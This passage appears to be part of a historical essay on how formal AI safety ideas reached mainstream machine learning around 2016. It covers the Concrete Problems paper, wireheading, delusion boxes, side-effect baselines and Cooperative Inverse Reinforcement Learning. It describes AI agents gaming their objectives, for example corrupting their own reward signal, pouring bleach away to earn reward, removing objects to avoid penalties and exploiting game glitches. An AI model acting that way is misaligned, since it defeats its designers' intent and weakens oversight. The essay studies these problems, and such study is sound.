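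Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and cited two critics of such discussions, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence. They wanted problems that people could test on existing systems. The formal papers had treated wireheading, in which an agent corrupts its own reward signal, as something an ideal agent would do. Amodei and colleagues instead listed it as one of six sources of reward hacking, and the other five could affect quite simple programs. For example, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. If an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, they become more popular still, so a brief burst of clicks can make an advert permanently dominant.

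Ring and Orseau had used their delusion box, which lets an agent replace its own observations, only in theoretical arguments. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments, pointing out that a programmer could attach a delusion box to any reinforcement learning environment. They also suggested building simulated worlds in which an agent could distort its own view naturally, for instance by bending the light that reaches it.

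Side effects needed more new thinking. One approach is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but the designers have to choose a baseline. Suppose the robot loses a point for every object that is not where it was at the start, and a colleague puts down two cups while it works. The robot can avoid losing two points by taking the cups away. If the designers instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still, the robot loses no points for the cups but still loses one for breaking a vase. This baseline fails in other cases, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues credited Armstrong with an earlier, informal discussion of the problem under the name "low-impact agents".

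### Who they cited

The reference list gives a rough measure of how much the six authors took from the formal groups. This count includes references that concern an AI's goals, safety or reasoning and have at least one author who belonged to one of the four groups or was an independent safety author such as Hibbard or Yampolskiy. It excludes DeepMind's papers on ordinary machine learning and the six authors' own works.

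By this rule, 21 of the 170 references (12%) qualify, including the research priorities article, which qualifies only through Dewey. Ten of the 21 appear in the discussion of the five problems. Eight of those ten concern reward hacking, two concern side effects, and none concern the other three problems.

None of the ten has an author on MIRI's staff. Amodei and colleagues cited six works by MIRI researchers, but only in the introduction or in a survey of related efforts, where they described MIRI's research as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. One of the six was the paper on delayed feedback that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had rated lowest. Four of the Amodei paper's authors were advising on that review, so they very likely knew about MIRI's results when they left them out of the main discussion.

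The 2015 research priorities paper is sharply different. Of its 85 references, 16 (19%) count under the same rule. Half of those have an author on MIRI's staff, and all 16 support the discussion of long-term research. Part of the difference is because Amodei and colleagues wrote only about machine learning.

### A robot that has to work out what a person wants

Also in June 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley released *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a formal model of value learning. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's method of inferring people's goals from their choices, and saw two faults in using it to align a robot. If the person wants coffee, a robot that copies the person's reward may learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have it. The method also assumes that the person acts efficiently and ignores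 the robot, whereas a good teacher slows down, explains and shows where the spare coffee is.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the person's reward. This gives the robot an incentive to learn what the person wants and the person an incentive to teach it, without anyone adding learning or teaching as a separate goal.

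In their example, the two make office supplies. If θ is how much the person cares about paperclips, on a scale from 0 to 1, then p paperclips and q staples are worth

$$\theta p+(1-\theta)q.$$

The person goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose it begins by treating every value of θ as equally likely, and the true value is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. From this the robot would learn only that θ is above one half, estimate it at 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips. The person does better to make one of each, which the robot can take as a sign of near-indifference:

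| The person makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.04 now to gain 3.2 later. With these numbers, the person does better by sending the signal whenever θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that behaving like an expert working alone is not always the best way to teach, and confirmed this in a simulated navigation task. From an expert's route, the robot learned where the highest reward was but little else. A teaching route passed through both high-reward areas, which gave the robot a better estimate of the whole map.

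They also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see θ, which is far easier than a general problem with two players and hidden information. The calculation was still very large because the planner must choose an action for the person under every possible θ. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, combinations at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor, and the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational, in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

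The model makes the strong assumptions that the person knows θ exactly and that θ never changes. The best result also requires the two players to agree on their strategies in advance, so that the robot interprets the person's action as a message. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the model as one approach to side effects, but thought practical systems of this kind were a long way off.

The paper reached mainstream researchers, whom the formal groups had not reached. It appeared at NIPS, and a general survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), described it for readers with no particular interest in safety.

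Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in the same year. Three of the paper's four authors, Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, are on its faculty, according to the centre's *Our People* page. The centre was the subject's first base in a leading US computer science department where doctoral students could work on it. People from the older groups also joined. Andrew Critch came from MIRI, and Michael Cohen, who had written safety theory with Hutter, became a postdoctoral researcher there.

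### Adopted, reinvented and dropped

Most of the ideas that mainstream researchers adopted and credited, such as the delusion box and wireheading, had a simple core that did not depend on AIXI. Amodei and colleagues also suggested rewarding an agent for the future states it plans to reach, so that designers could penalise a plan to replace the reward function before the agent carried it out. They cited Hibbard and the Canberra paper on self-modification for similar ideas.

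Other ideas reappeared without clear evidence that they came from the earlier work. Dewey's 2011 value learner was uncertain about which utility function was right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same kind of uncertainty, but they traced their model to Russell's own work from 1998 and 2000 and cited no paper from the four groups in their review of related research. The mathematics was probably reinvented. It is less clear that the idea was, because Russell had written the research priorities with Dewey, and one of Russell's doctoral students, Nick Hay, had looked into AIXI and safety for SIAI before 2008.

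Amodei and colleagues also proposed "variable indifference", in which an agent would optimise some things without trying to influence others. This closely resembles Armstrong's utility indifference. They cited no source where they introduced it, but their reference list includes Armstrong's report, so they had borrowed or adapted the idea.

Much of the theory in the 2015 priorities, including the Löbian obstacle, decision theory and logical uncertainty, was absent from the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. AIXI's formula was also left out. Amodei and colleagues called shutdown an interesting problem in its own right and cited Orseau and Armstrong and a new Berkeley paper on off switches, but they did not cite the paper that had introduced the term "corrigibility". MIRI had meanwhile announced its own machine learning agenda, which also covered side effects.

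### What caused the change?

The formal papers alone cannot have been enough to reach mainstream researchers, because the delusion box had been in print for five years before anyone at Google Brain proposed an experiment with it.

Publicity, money and more capable systems all arrived between 2013 and 2016, so their effects are hard to separate. In the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report*, Tegmark wrote that the institute had "helped the beneficial-AI movement go mainstream", and the report points to safety workshops it helped organise at ICML and NIPS. The institute was describing its own success to donors, but part of its claim has independent support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) acknowledges that one of the institute's 2015 grants paid for Christiano's work, and Russell also received a grant. However, Google and OpenAI employed four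 of Christiano's co-authors and could have paid for the paper without the institute's help.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited recent successes in video games and Go, and argued that reinforcement learning, more complex environments and greater autonomy were making accidents more likely. It suggested that few people had studied dangerous reward hacking because an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can do it. By 2016, learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. Technical progress is the best supported of the three causes because it also explains why the new work took the form of experiments. Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference could make researchers willing to discuss safety, but could not give them anything to test.

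The formal work influenced what the new researchers studied more than when they started. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had large literatures in machine learning and statistics, and would probably have been on any list of safety problems. Reward hacking and side effects had been studied much less. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites ten of the formal groups' papers in its main discussion, all in the sections on those two problems. People connected to the groups also influenced the paper. Its section on scalable oversight cites none of the groups' papers, but draws heavily on an informal essay by Christiano, who had been working with MIRI since 2012. Legg and Orseau gave detailed feedback on the paper, and Dewey and MIRI's Jessica Taylor took part in discussions about it.
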